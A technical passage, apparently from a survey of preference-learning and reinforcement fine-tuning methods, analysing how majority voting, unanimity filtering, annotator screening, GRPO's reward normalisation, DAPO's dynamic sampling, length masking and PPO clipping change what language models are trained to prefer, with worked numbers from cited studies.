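Suppose 60% of people prefer response y to y′, and a developer asks three randomly chosen people about each comparison. The majority of the three favours y with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

All three annotators choose y 21.6% of the time and y′ 6.4%. A unanimity filter therefore keeps 28% of such comparisons, and y wins 77% (0.216/0.28) of the comparisons that remain.

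| People who prefer y | Majority label is y | Unanimous label is y | Comparisons kept by unanimity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 77% | 28% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% | 52% |
| 95% | 99% | over 99.9% | 86% |

Keeping only the comparisons on which all annotators agree has the same effect as weighting the labels. Suppose three people label each comparison, and each independently has a 60% chance of choosing y over y′. A vote for y stays in the data only if the other two people also chose y, which happens 36% of the time. A vote for y′ stays only 16% of the time, so each vote for y effectively counts 2.25 times as much as a vote for y′.

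The filter cubes the odds between the two responses, which triples the reward gap that DPO learns. If everyone shares the same Bradley–Terry rewards, tripling every gap preserves the ranking and has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by three. In the earlier 60–40 example with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO multiplied the reference policy's odds of y against y′ by about 58. Training on majority labels multiplies them by about 450, and training only on unanimous labels multiplies them by about 190,000.

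More raters per comparison make the distortion worse. The majority among five raters favours y 68% of the time, and the majority among 101 favours it 98% of the time. If the developer instead trained on each vote separately, the extra votes would give a more precise estimate of the 60–40 split.

Neither method reverses the majority on a single pair, but majority voting can change the ranking of three or more responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer y₂ to y₁, 95% prefer y₁ to y₃, and 70% prefer y₂ to y₃. If the dataset contains every pair equally often, y₁ wins 67.5% of its comparisons and y₂ wins 65%, so DPO ranks y₁ first. With majority labels from three raters, y₁ wins 67% and y₂ wins 72%, so DPO ranks y₂ first. Majority voting adds little to y₁'s 95% win rate against y₃ but more to y₂'s lower win rates against y₁ and y₃. If 30% of people rank y₂ last and hardly anyone ranks y₁ last, majority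 voting puts a more divisive response above a widely acceptable one.

The filter also reduces the weight of contested prompts. It keeps 28% of comparisons on prompts with 60% agreement, but 86% on prompts with 95% agreement. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of comparisons at these two levels, about a quarter of those that remain are contested. Overlap weights in treatment studies do the opposite and favour evenly split cases. As with other weights on whole prompts, the reduction matters mainly when the model is too limited to fit every prompt well, because it would then fit the agreed prompts at the expense of the contested ones.

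Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, some with majority labels and others with every annotator's label. On pairs with high agreement, the average probability that a model assigned to the response it scored higher was 79% with majority labels and 67% with all labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it was 66% and 58%, so majority voting led to stronger predicted preferences even where people saw no clear winner. Using every label didn't fully solve this problem, because both kinds of model still predicted similar reward gaps whether annotators agreed or disagreed.

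### Screening the annotators

Some developers filter annotators instead of individual votes. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, describes a test for the contractors who supplied its training data. Candidates ranked model outputs and flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers' answers as a soft cut-off.

Such a test could change the target. Suppose annotators belong to two camps that agree on 70% of prompts, with 60% of annotators in the larger camp, and the researchers who wrote the reference answers share the larger camp's views. A careful member of the smaller camp matches the reference answers on only 70% of prompts and fails the test. After screening, only the larger camp remains, so every 60–40 split becomes 100–0. The data look cleaner because the remaining annotators agree more often.

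OpenAI compared its screened contractors with a group who had not taken the screening test, and both preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate. This suggests that the model's overall advantage didn't depend on the screened group's tastes. The comparison is weaker evidence about the minority of prompts on which the two groups might have wanted different answers.

### Five ways of combining the same ratings

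Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested several ways of handling disagreement on the same data. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. On average, about three people rated each response. Their ratings differed in 85% of cases, counting even one-point differences on a five-point scale.

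The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table gives the average change in this score relative to the models before DPO.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
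| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one random rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting and consensus filtering weaken alignment by suppressing minority views. The ordering fits that explanation, but the five datasets also differ in size. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while the methods that assign one label per response give at most 1,761. If people disagreed on about 85% of responses, the unanimous set would contain around 260.

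The random-rater result suggests that dataset size matters a great deal. A randomly chosen person prefers each response as often as the population does, so using one random rater should have roughly the same target as keeping every rating. Yet it reduced toxicity much less (−0.146 against −0.242). The unanimous set was far smaller still, so its poor result could come largely from a lack of data. Training on a random sample of the same size would help separate the effect of size from the effect of dropping disagreements.

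The result for averaging is stronger evidence for preserving disagreement. Like majority vote, averaging gives one label per response, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. When two people rate a response 1 and a third rates it 5, the average rounds to 2 while the majority vote is 1, so averaging keeps some trace of the third person's view.

Even a perfectly controlled version of this experiment would not show whose preferences the models had learned. Men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's. Lower toxicity could therefore mean that a model had moved closer to women's judgments and further from men's. A model that refused every request might also score well on toxicity, although few raters would want that. To find out whose preferences a model learned, researchers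 would have to compare its choices with those of new raters from each group.

### When unanimity recovers the average reward

Shirali and colleagues describe a setting in which deleting disagreements recovers their target, the average reward across types of annotator, which DPO normally misses.

Suppose there are m equally common types, and one person of each type judges every pair. Let Δ_u be the reward gap between y and y′ for type u. Under Bradley–Terry, that person chooses y with probability σ(Δ_u) and y′ with probability σ(−Δ_u). The ratio of these probabilities is exp(Δ_u). Multiplying over the types gives

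P(all choose y) / P(all choose y′) = exp( Δ₁ + … + Δ_m ) = exp( m · Δ̄ ),

where Δ̄ is the average gap. Among unanimous comparisons, y therefore wins with probability σ(m · Δ̄). The strength of each type's preference counts because people who strongly dislike a response rarely join a unanimous vote for it.

Ordinary DPO would learn a gap of m · Δ̄ from these comparisons, which has the right sign but is m times too large. Proposition 6.1 corrects the size with a rescaled loss. If h is the policy's own reward gap in favour of the winner, the loss is

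−log σ( m · h )

for a unanimous vote and zero for a split vote. With unlimited data and a flexible policy, the minimum is at the average gap. The surviving labels also follow a single Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the result no longer depends on how often each pair appears, provided that the pairs connect all the responses.

The result assumes that the types of annotator are equally common. In the earlier example, where 90% of annotators slightly prefer one response and 10% find it offensive, one vote from each type would give the minority half the influence. To represent the population, each panel would need nine people from the majority and one from the minority. All ten would agree on only about one comparison in 6,400.

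A better loss can't avoid this waste. Theorem 6.2 states that with more than three types, any direct loss that recovers the best policy must ignore split votes. A loss is direct if it depends on a pair only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to the two responses.

The proof considers how each pattern of votes raises or lowers the policy's reward gap. At the correct average gap, these effects must cancel for every combination of preferences with that average.

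1. Suppose some types almost always choose y, others almost always choose y′, and only one type is unsure. Only two patterns of votes then occur, and both are split. For their pushes to cancel, the two must have opposite directions and sizes in a fixed ratio.
2. Now suppose two types are unsure. Four patterns can occur, and with at least four types, all four can be split votes. Step 1 already fixes the relative sizes of their pushes, but pushes of those sizes generally fail to cancel.
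3. The only way to satisfy both conditions is for every split vote to have no push at all.

Developers can still use the split votes if they give up direct training. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the models' rewards and using the average to relabel the comparisons. Developers can then run DPO on the new labels. This method uses every vote but needs enough data to train a reward model for each type.

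### A test with simulated annotators

Shirali and colleagues tested the rescaled loss on the language model Llama-3-8B. They took 160,800 prompts with paired responses from an existing dataset and replaced the human labels with simulated ones. One type of simulated annotator preferred long conversations, another short ones and a third medium ones.

For the ordinary methods, one randomly chosen annotator type labelled each pair. For the new loss, the researchers repeatedly sampled votes from all three types until the votes agreed. They then measured how often each trained model ranked 17,104 test pairs in the same order as the true average reward.

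| | Random type labels each pair | All three types agree |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Both improved by 4.3 percentage points on average over five runs. For DPO, the gain ranged from 1 to nearly 9 points between runs.

Because the researchers kept sampling until the types agreed, they didn't discard any pairs. Both training sets were the same size, although the unanimous one required many more simulated votes. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of the new target without the data loss a real filter would cause. A developer who asked each type once and deleted the disagreements would have fewer pairs to train on, and the improvement might shrink or disappear.

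### Why three random raters give a different answer

The derivation needs exactly one vote from each type. Three people chosen at random might all belong to the same type, in which case their agreement reflects only that type's preferences.

Shirali and colleagues give an example about summaries that shows the difference. Three equally common types assign these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
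|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Long and short summaries have the highest average reward. DPO still ranks medium summaries first, because annotator types B and C prefer medium to long, and types A and C prefer medium to short.

Now apply the unanimity filter and the rescaled loss to comparisons of long and medium summaries.

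| Panel | All choose long | All choose medium | Comparisons kept | Learned gap in favour of long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person of each type | 6.9% | 2.5% | 9.4% | +0.33 |
| Three random people | 12.3% | 12.7% | 25.0% | −0.01 |

If each panel has one person of each type, the loss recovers the true average gap of 0.33. With random panels, it slightly favours medium summaries, as ordinary DPO does. A random person chooses long 49.7% of the time, so three agree on long with probability 0.497³ and on medium with probability 0.503³, whatever mix of opinions produced the 49.7%. Dividing the resulting gap by three gives only the information already in the original vote share. The filter therefore discards three quarters of the comparisons without adding any information about the strength of people's preferences.

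Most datasets resemble the second row because developers rarely know which types of annotator exist. Demographic groups are a poor substitute for these types, whose members all share the same rewards. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within groups such as women, conservatives or Black participants was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel with one person from each demographic group would therefore still average over differences within groups.

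### Disagreement without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often have no preference to report, contrary to what we have assumed so far. People answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and they form judgments on the spot from whatever the wording makes prominent. If a split vote consists of such answers, dropping the comparison does not remove anyone's considered view.

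The evidence comes from cases where the same person rated identical or very similar material more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs of ratings from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored an ordinary exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave a score of 100 to one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

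A unanimity filter is a poor way to remove such answers. Three people who choose at random still agree a quarter of the time, and the filter keeps those labels. It deletes the other three quarters, but it would also delete about three quarters of the comparisons on which people had firm but evenly divided opinions. Asking the same person twice, as in the earlier 68–32 example, distinguishes random answers from firm opinions much better.

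Screening out inconsistent annotators also changes the target. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

The change could be an improvement, because someone who answers at random on a 100-point scale averages about 50, which would make very harmful prompts look milder than they are. But consistent annotators may have stricter views, in which case the filter would make the data less representative of everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so it is difficult to correct for the filter by reweighting known groups. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

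### Minority judgments behind a majority label

A majority label is the same whether annotators voted 3–0 or 2–1. Two 2026 studies examined the disagreement that such labels omit, although neither trained a language model on preferences.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people judged each prompt, and they could accept as many of its three responses as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most of the panel accepted. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which some people would give as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others as 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

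The figure of 79% doesn't show that groups of Malaysians judge responses from different cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they rated, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different perspectives, since they gave coherent local or practical justifications for some discarded responses. The high acceptance rate does show that a response can lose a comparison and still be acceptable to most people.

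*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied a dataset of social media posts in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on nearly half the posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. A classifier trained on majority labels was about 80% accurate on posts with full agreement and 58% accurate on disputed ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a 2–1 vote is harder to predict than a 3–0 vote.

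When the classifier mislabelled posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%. The average was 65% for a classifier trained on the vote shares and 50% for one that modelled each annotator separately. Keeping the minority votes therefore made these two classifiers less overconfident, but neither was significantly better at choosing the majority's label on these posts.

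Muhumuza and colleagues also checked whether careless reading could explain the disagreements. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who chose different labels for a boundary post, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, which suggests they noticed the same content and judged it differently. A 2–1 split could still come from one person's mistake, and with only three votes per post the researchers couldn't tell how often that happened.

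## GRPO: dividing by the spread of rewards and skipping prompts

Majority votes and unanimity filters change a dataset before training begins. GRPO instead samples new responses from the current policy at every step, so the weight it gives each prompt changes as the model improves. Developers use it mainly for tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check each response and give it a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

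For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses and gives response i the score

A_i = ( r_i − group mean ) / ( group standard deviation ).

Training makes responses with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If two of eight responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, it scores +2.65. Without dividing by the standard deviation, a right response would score 0.75 in the first case and 0.875 in the second.

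### The arcsine objective

Subtracting the mean reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO maximises. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. Plain policy gradient, which uses the raw rewards, maximises the average of p over prompts. The derivation for GRPO assumes a very large group and has three steps.

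1. The gradient of p is E[ r ∇log π(y | x) ]. Because probabilities always sum to one, E[ ∇log π(y | x) ] is zero, so replacing r with r − p leaves this expression unchanged.
2. A right-or-wrong reward has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). GRPO's expected update is therefore ∇p / √(p(1 − p)).
3. The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). By the chain rule, the expected update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

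GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, so it weights a small gain in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table gives this weight and two figures for groups of eight.

| Success probability p | Weight, very large groups | Weight, groups of 8 | Chance that all 8 responses score alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.86 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.33 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 2.47 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.61 | 92% |

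The figures are the same for 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, so GRPO favours very easy prompts as much as very hard ones.

These weights apply to gains in p, which are harder to make when p is near 0 or 1. If a model had one adjustable number per prompt, the gradient of p would be p(1 − p), so the weighted update would have size √(p(1 − p)). This is still largest at p = 0.5, which is why *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as concentrating on questions of intermediate difficulty. A prompt with a 1% success rate gets an update 20% as large as one with a 50% success rate, compared with 4% under plain policy gradient.

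Davis and Recht show that fine-tuning only on correct responses approximately maximises log p, with weight 1/p. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation, they show, approximately maximises the log-odds of success. They see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to p itself.

### Groups of practical size

Developers typically sample 8 or 16 responses per prompt, which makes the weights much more even. When right answers are rare, a group of G responses that contains any usually contains just one, and that answer's score can't exceed √(G − 1). As p falls, the weight on a gain in p therefore levels off at √(G − 1), or 2.65 for groups of eight, instead of growing without limit. In groups of 64, a prompt with p = 1% has a weight of 6.7.

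Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate the effect using real data from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a small language model's success rate on each. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would contribute 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, respectively.

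The difference matters when a model can't improve on every prompt. Suppose it can raise its success rate either from 50% to 60% on one prompt or from 1% to 7% on another. The first option is better for average success, with a gain of 10 points against 6, but the second is better under the arcsine objective, with a gain of 0.34 against 0.20. With groups of eight responses, the first is better again, with a gain of about 0.19 against 0.15. People usually choose the number of responses per prompt based on available compute, but here it also determines which model scores best.

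### Skipping prompts whose responses all score alike

If every response in a group is right, or every one is wrong, each reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the reward gradient. For a group of G responses, each right with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick calculate that it would waste 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math. It would still waste 17% of groups of 64, partly because the small model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none.

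*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong responses. Its dynamic sampling draws extra prompts until such groups fill the batch. According to *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained with a modified version, this typically means sampling three times as many prompts as the batch needs.

Dynamic sampling looks like trimming, but it leaves the expected direction of the reward gradient unchanged. Let g be the update from the group of a randomly drawn prompt, and let s be the share of groups that score alike. Since g = 0 in those groups,

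E[ g ] = (1 − s) · E[ g | mixed group ],

so the average update from the groups that remain is E[ g ]/(1 − s). With s = 0.44, it is 1.8 times as long as before and points the same way. Hard prompts enter the batch less often, but they already contributed less often.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that scores in the retained groups are biased estimates of how much better a response is than average, with or without the division. This is compatible with the calculation above because the bias appears when we consider only the retained groups, whereas the expected gradient also counts the zeros from the skipped groups.

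The result depends on replacing a uniform group with one from a newly drawn prompt. If a developer instead keeps sampling the same prompt until its responses differ, this divides each prompt's update by that prompt's chance of producing a mixed group. With groups of eight, the weight at p = 0.01 rises from 2.6 to 34, while the weight at p = 0.5 barely changes. Bay and Yearick's simulation of DAPO appears to work this way, since its extra sampling fell mostly on the easiest and hardest prompts. That would help explain why DAPO improved the hardest prompts fastest.

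A KL penalty is another exception. The penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference policy when a group has uniform rewards, and skipping the group removes that pull. DAPO avoids the problem because it doesn't use a KL penalty.

### Filtering by pass rate before training

Some developers measure the starting model's success rate on every prompt and discard the very easy and very hard ones before training. The discarded prompts stay out however much the model improves, whereas dynamic sampling skips a prompt only for the current step and can use it later, once the model begins to solve it.

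The filter also relies on a noisy estimate, as trimming on estimated propensity scores does. If a developer tries each prompt eight times and drops those with no right answer, the filter will remove 43% of the prompts with a true success rate of 10% and 92% of those with a rate of 1%. More attempts would reduce these errors, but they wouldn't show which prompts the model could learn to solve later. A permanent filter also removes prompts that the starting model always solves. If the model gets worse at one of them during training, the filter leaves the decline uncorrected, whereas dynamic sampling uses the prompt again as soon as a group contains a wrong answer.

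Liu, Cao and colleagues tested weights in self-distillation, a related method in which a model that has seen feedback on its answers teaches the same model without the feedback. Recalculating the weights at each step from the current success rate worked better than calculating them once before training.

### Masking answers that reach the length limit

Developers also set a maximum length for responses during training. A response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong. Some developers mask these responses, giving them a score of zero, to avoid punishing reasoning that was on the right track.

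Let f be the probability that a response finishes in time and s the probability that a finished response is right. Marking unfinished responses wrong means maximising the overall success rate, f · s, whose gradient is

f ∇s + s ∇f.

If the developer masks unfinished responses and takes the group mean over finished ones only, the expected gradient without division by the standard deviation is approximately

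E[ 1(finished) · (r − s) ∇log π ] = ∇(f s) − s ∇f = f ∇s.

Masking removes the term that rewards finishing. A policy that finishes half its responses and gets 80% of those right has an overall success rate of 40%. If it shifts to finishing 20% and getting 90% of those right, overall success falls to 18%, yet masking favours the change. A flexible model with unlimited data could still learn to finish every response correctly, but under masking that policy scores the same as one that rarely finishes and is right whenever it does.

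The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same pattern in practice. With one form of masking, accuracy on finished responses kept rising while overall training accuracy fell.

Masking also shifts weight between prompts, because f multiplies the remaining gradient. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that over 75% of responses to AIME, a hard mathematics competition, exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for the easier MATH500 benchmark. At that limit, f would be below 0.25 for AIME problems and about 0.85 for MATH500.

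Whether masking unfinished responses helps depends on why they exceed the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking improved training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens but hurt at 32,000. With a short limit, many unfinished responses would have reached a correct answer, so marking them wrong adds noise. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found clear benefits at 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, masking led to longer responses, and the responses it removed were mostly unproductive. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) masks only some unfinished responses, for example by not masking those that repeat themselves. Masking all unfinished responses produced a fast early gain followed by a decline, while selective masking was more stable and ended with better performance.

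### What happens to strength of preference

Developers can also use GRPO with a reward model trained on human preferences, whose rewards can take many values. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes information about how much better one response is than another.

In a group of two, the better response always scores +1 and the worse one −1. Vojnovic and Yun point out that these scores depend only on the order of the rewards, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10. In larger groups, the scores also depend on the relative sizes of the gaps. In a group of three, rewards of 10, 9 and 0 give scores of 0.8, 0.6 and −1.4, while 10, 1 and 0 give 1.4, −0.6 and −0.8. But multiplying every reward by 100 would change none of these scores, so they don't reflect how much the choice of response matters on a given prompt.

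Vojnovic and Yun look for stationary policies, which GRPO leaves unchanged once it reaches them. Let S(y) be the expected score of response y in a group drawn from the policy, and S̄ the policy's average score. Every response that keeps a positive probability satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − (S(y) − S̄)/β ).

The standard objective instead multiplies π_ref(y) by exp( r(y)/β ) and rescales. The difference comes partly from the normalised scores and partly from how GRPO computes its penalty. At a stationary policy, the penalty has the gradient of KL( π_ref ‖ π ) rather than the usual KL( π ‖ π_ref ). Using the usual KL divergence would restore the exponential form, but with the normalised scores in place of r(y).

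The next table applies both formulas to a prompt with two possible responses. The reference policy chooses the better one 20% of the time, and β is 1.

| Reward gap | Standard objective | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 45% | 67% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 45% | 67% |

The probability of the better response depends strongly on the reward gap under the standard objective, but under GRPO it depends on the group size and not on the gap. For very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun interpret the division as replacing β with β times the standard deviation of the rewards, so a prompt with small reward differences gets a weaker penalty.

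Mroueh reaches a similar result for right-or-wrong rewards with the usual KL divergence. Right answers have weight √((1 − p)/p) and wrong ones √(p/(1 − p)), so GRPO mainly reinforces successes when they are rare and mainly punishes failures when they are rare. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the success probability settles where

p = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) · exp( −1/(β √(p(1 − p))) ) ).

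Mroueh proves that this value exceeds p_ref, the reference policy's success rate. When p_ref is 20% and β = 1, the value is 68%, compared with 40% under the standard objective.

Some developers subtract the KL penalty from the reward before calculating the scores. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that this gives yet another objective, because the penalty then changes the mean and standard deviation. They recommend adding the penalty after the division.

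When annotators disagree, ignoring how strongly each one prefers a response can reverse which response training favours. In Shirali and colleagues' earlier example, 90% of annotators prefer y₂ by 0.5 and the other 10% prefer y₁ by 10.5. Suppose a randomly chosen annotator scores both responses in each group of two. The average gap in favour of y₂ is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.6, so training favours y₁ without the division. With the division, each annotator gives y₂ a score of +1 or −1. The average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training favours y₂. Averaging the annotators' rewards before computing the scores would put y₁ ahead again.

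Normalisation can also distort scores when a group combines users who give rewards on different scales. Suppose a group contains two responses for one user, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.9, and two for another, with rewards of 0.2 and 0.3. The second user's better response gets a score of −0.8 because its reward is below the group mean of 0.55. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) identifies two errors, the wrong mean and the wrong standard deviation. If the policy is told which user it is answering, the wrong mean mostly adds noise, since an offset shared by all of a user's responses cancels on average. The wrong standard deviation changes how much weight that user gets in training.

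*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward against the past rewards of similar users. In a test of picking a user's next film from four options, its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 63.8% for GRPO. This average doesn't show whether users with unusual tastes benefited.

### Forecasts of random events

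So far, the weights for right-or-wrong rewards have depended only on the prompt and the current policy. When rewards also depend on chance, dividing by their spread can weight outcomes differently, which changes the best response even for a fully flexible model.

Suppose a model forecasts an event that happens 80% of the time. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, a rule under which the best forecast is the true probability. In a group of two, the model forecasts 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If it doesn't, they are −1.20 and −2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Dividing by these values makes each occurrence count 4.4 times as much as each non-occurrence. By the label-weight formula for DPO, the best forecast becomes

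(4.4 × 0.8) / (4.4 × 0.8 + 0.2) ≈ 95%.

This target changes with the model's forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO made models overconfident about random outcomes and that removing the division restored accurate probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting model, omits the division for this reason. The paper proves that the target stays correct only if the rewards have the same spread under every outcome, and notes that unequal spreads can also make forecasts too cautious.

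### Arguments for and against the division

Davis and Recht point out that the division needn't change the final model, though they don't argue for dividing. A sufficiently expressive model reaches the same optimum under any increasing function of p, because it can answer every prompt correctly. This is the well-specified case in Kallus's lemma. This argument applies to right-or-wrong rewards without a penalty, but not to the forecasting example, where the weights depend on the outcome.

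In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing by the standard deviation speeds up training. Curvature measures how quickly a gradient changes as the parameters move, and low curvature allows larger steps. For a simplified model, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most proportional to p(1 − p). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore takes larger steps where they are safer.

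In the paper's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by the spread of rewards raised training accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones by step 300. A 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems showed no clear difference. This fits the paper's theory, which predicts a benefit only when prompts differ in how much their rewards vary.

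Taking a larger step on a prompt gives it more weight. These weights affect only the speed of training unless prompts compete. When they do, training stops where the weighted gradients cancel, which may not be where average success is highest. Ge and colleagues' first proof assumes that the gradients of different prompts don't interfere, but they found that the gradients became increasingly related during training. They therefore also propose sampling prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards before dividing by it. The two factors cancel, so the expected update again points in the direction that increases average success.

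Giving rare successes extra weight can also reward lucky guesses. In a group of 16 answers, a single right answer scores 3.87 whether the model reasoned or guessed, while each right answer in an evenly split group scores 1. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, gave every right answer the same score instead. A small model trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. But a variant of GRPO without the division also averaged 34.2%, so the division alone doesn't explain the difference.

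The shared-optimum argument also doesn't determine which correct answers the model keeps. A policy has p = 1 whether it always gives the same correct answer or spreads its probability over many. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows that training tends to lose the rare ones. Suppose the policy is right half the time and uses an unusual correct method in 5% of all responses. The probability that a group produces an update but doesn't contain that method is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. These updates raise the probability of the correct answers that appeared, partly by lowering the probability of those that didn't.

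They measured the loss with pass@256, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Increasing the group size from two to eight improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced pass@256 on a mathematics competition. Giving less weight to groups with many right answers raised the average pass@256 of a 7-billion-parameter model from 64.1% to 70.3%. The same change helped DAPO, so the problem isn't specific to standard GRPO. It comes from learning from a limited sample of correct answers, and dividing by the spread of rewards only affects how strongly each group contributes.

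A KL penalty would in principle preserve rare methods. Mroueh's solution multiplies the reference policy's probability of each correct answer to a prompt by the same factor, so an unusual method keeps the share of correct answers it had under that policy. DAPO drops the penalty, so nothing in its objective favours a varied set of correct answers over a single one.

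## PPO clipping and the random-reward experiments

The analysis of GRPO so far has left out clipping, a rule that GRPO takes from PPO. Both methods often make several updates on one batch of responses, and clipping limits how far those updates push each token's probability. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Spurious Rewards* that clipping also makes a model repeat what it already tends to say, even when its rewards are random. Other researchers have since challenged that explanation.

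### When clipping removes a gradient

Let ρ be a token's importance ratio, A the score of the response that contains it, and ε the width of the clipping band, often 0.2. For each token, PPO and GRPO maximise

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the band with the nearest limit. If A is positive, the expression grows with ρ until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that, the minimum is the constant 1.2A, which has no gradient. If A is negative, the expression becomes constant once the ratio falls below 0.8.

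| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive score | Full gradient | Full gradient | No gradient |
| Negative score | No gradient | Full gradient | Full gradient |

PPO clipping therefore masks a token once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its score favours. Unlike a patient with a capped weight, a masked token contributes nothing to the update. Tokens that have moved the wrong way aren't masked, so a token with a negative score and a ratio of 3 counts three times as much as it would at a ratio of 1.

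Clipping doesn't strictly keep probabilities within the band. One large update can move a token's probability past a limit, and updates for other tokens can push it further because they change the same parameters. Clipping also has no effect on the first update on a new batch, when every ratio should equal 1.

### Why the limits favour common tokens

PPO's clipping limits are proportional to the probability a token had when the model generated the batch. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. The more likely token can also rise further on the log-odds scale.

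| Starting probability | Upper limit | Lower limit | Room to rise, in log-odds | Room to fall, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.79 | 0.81 |

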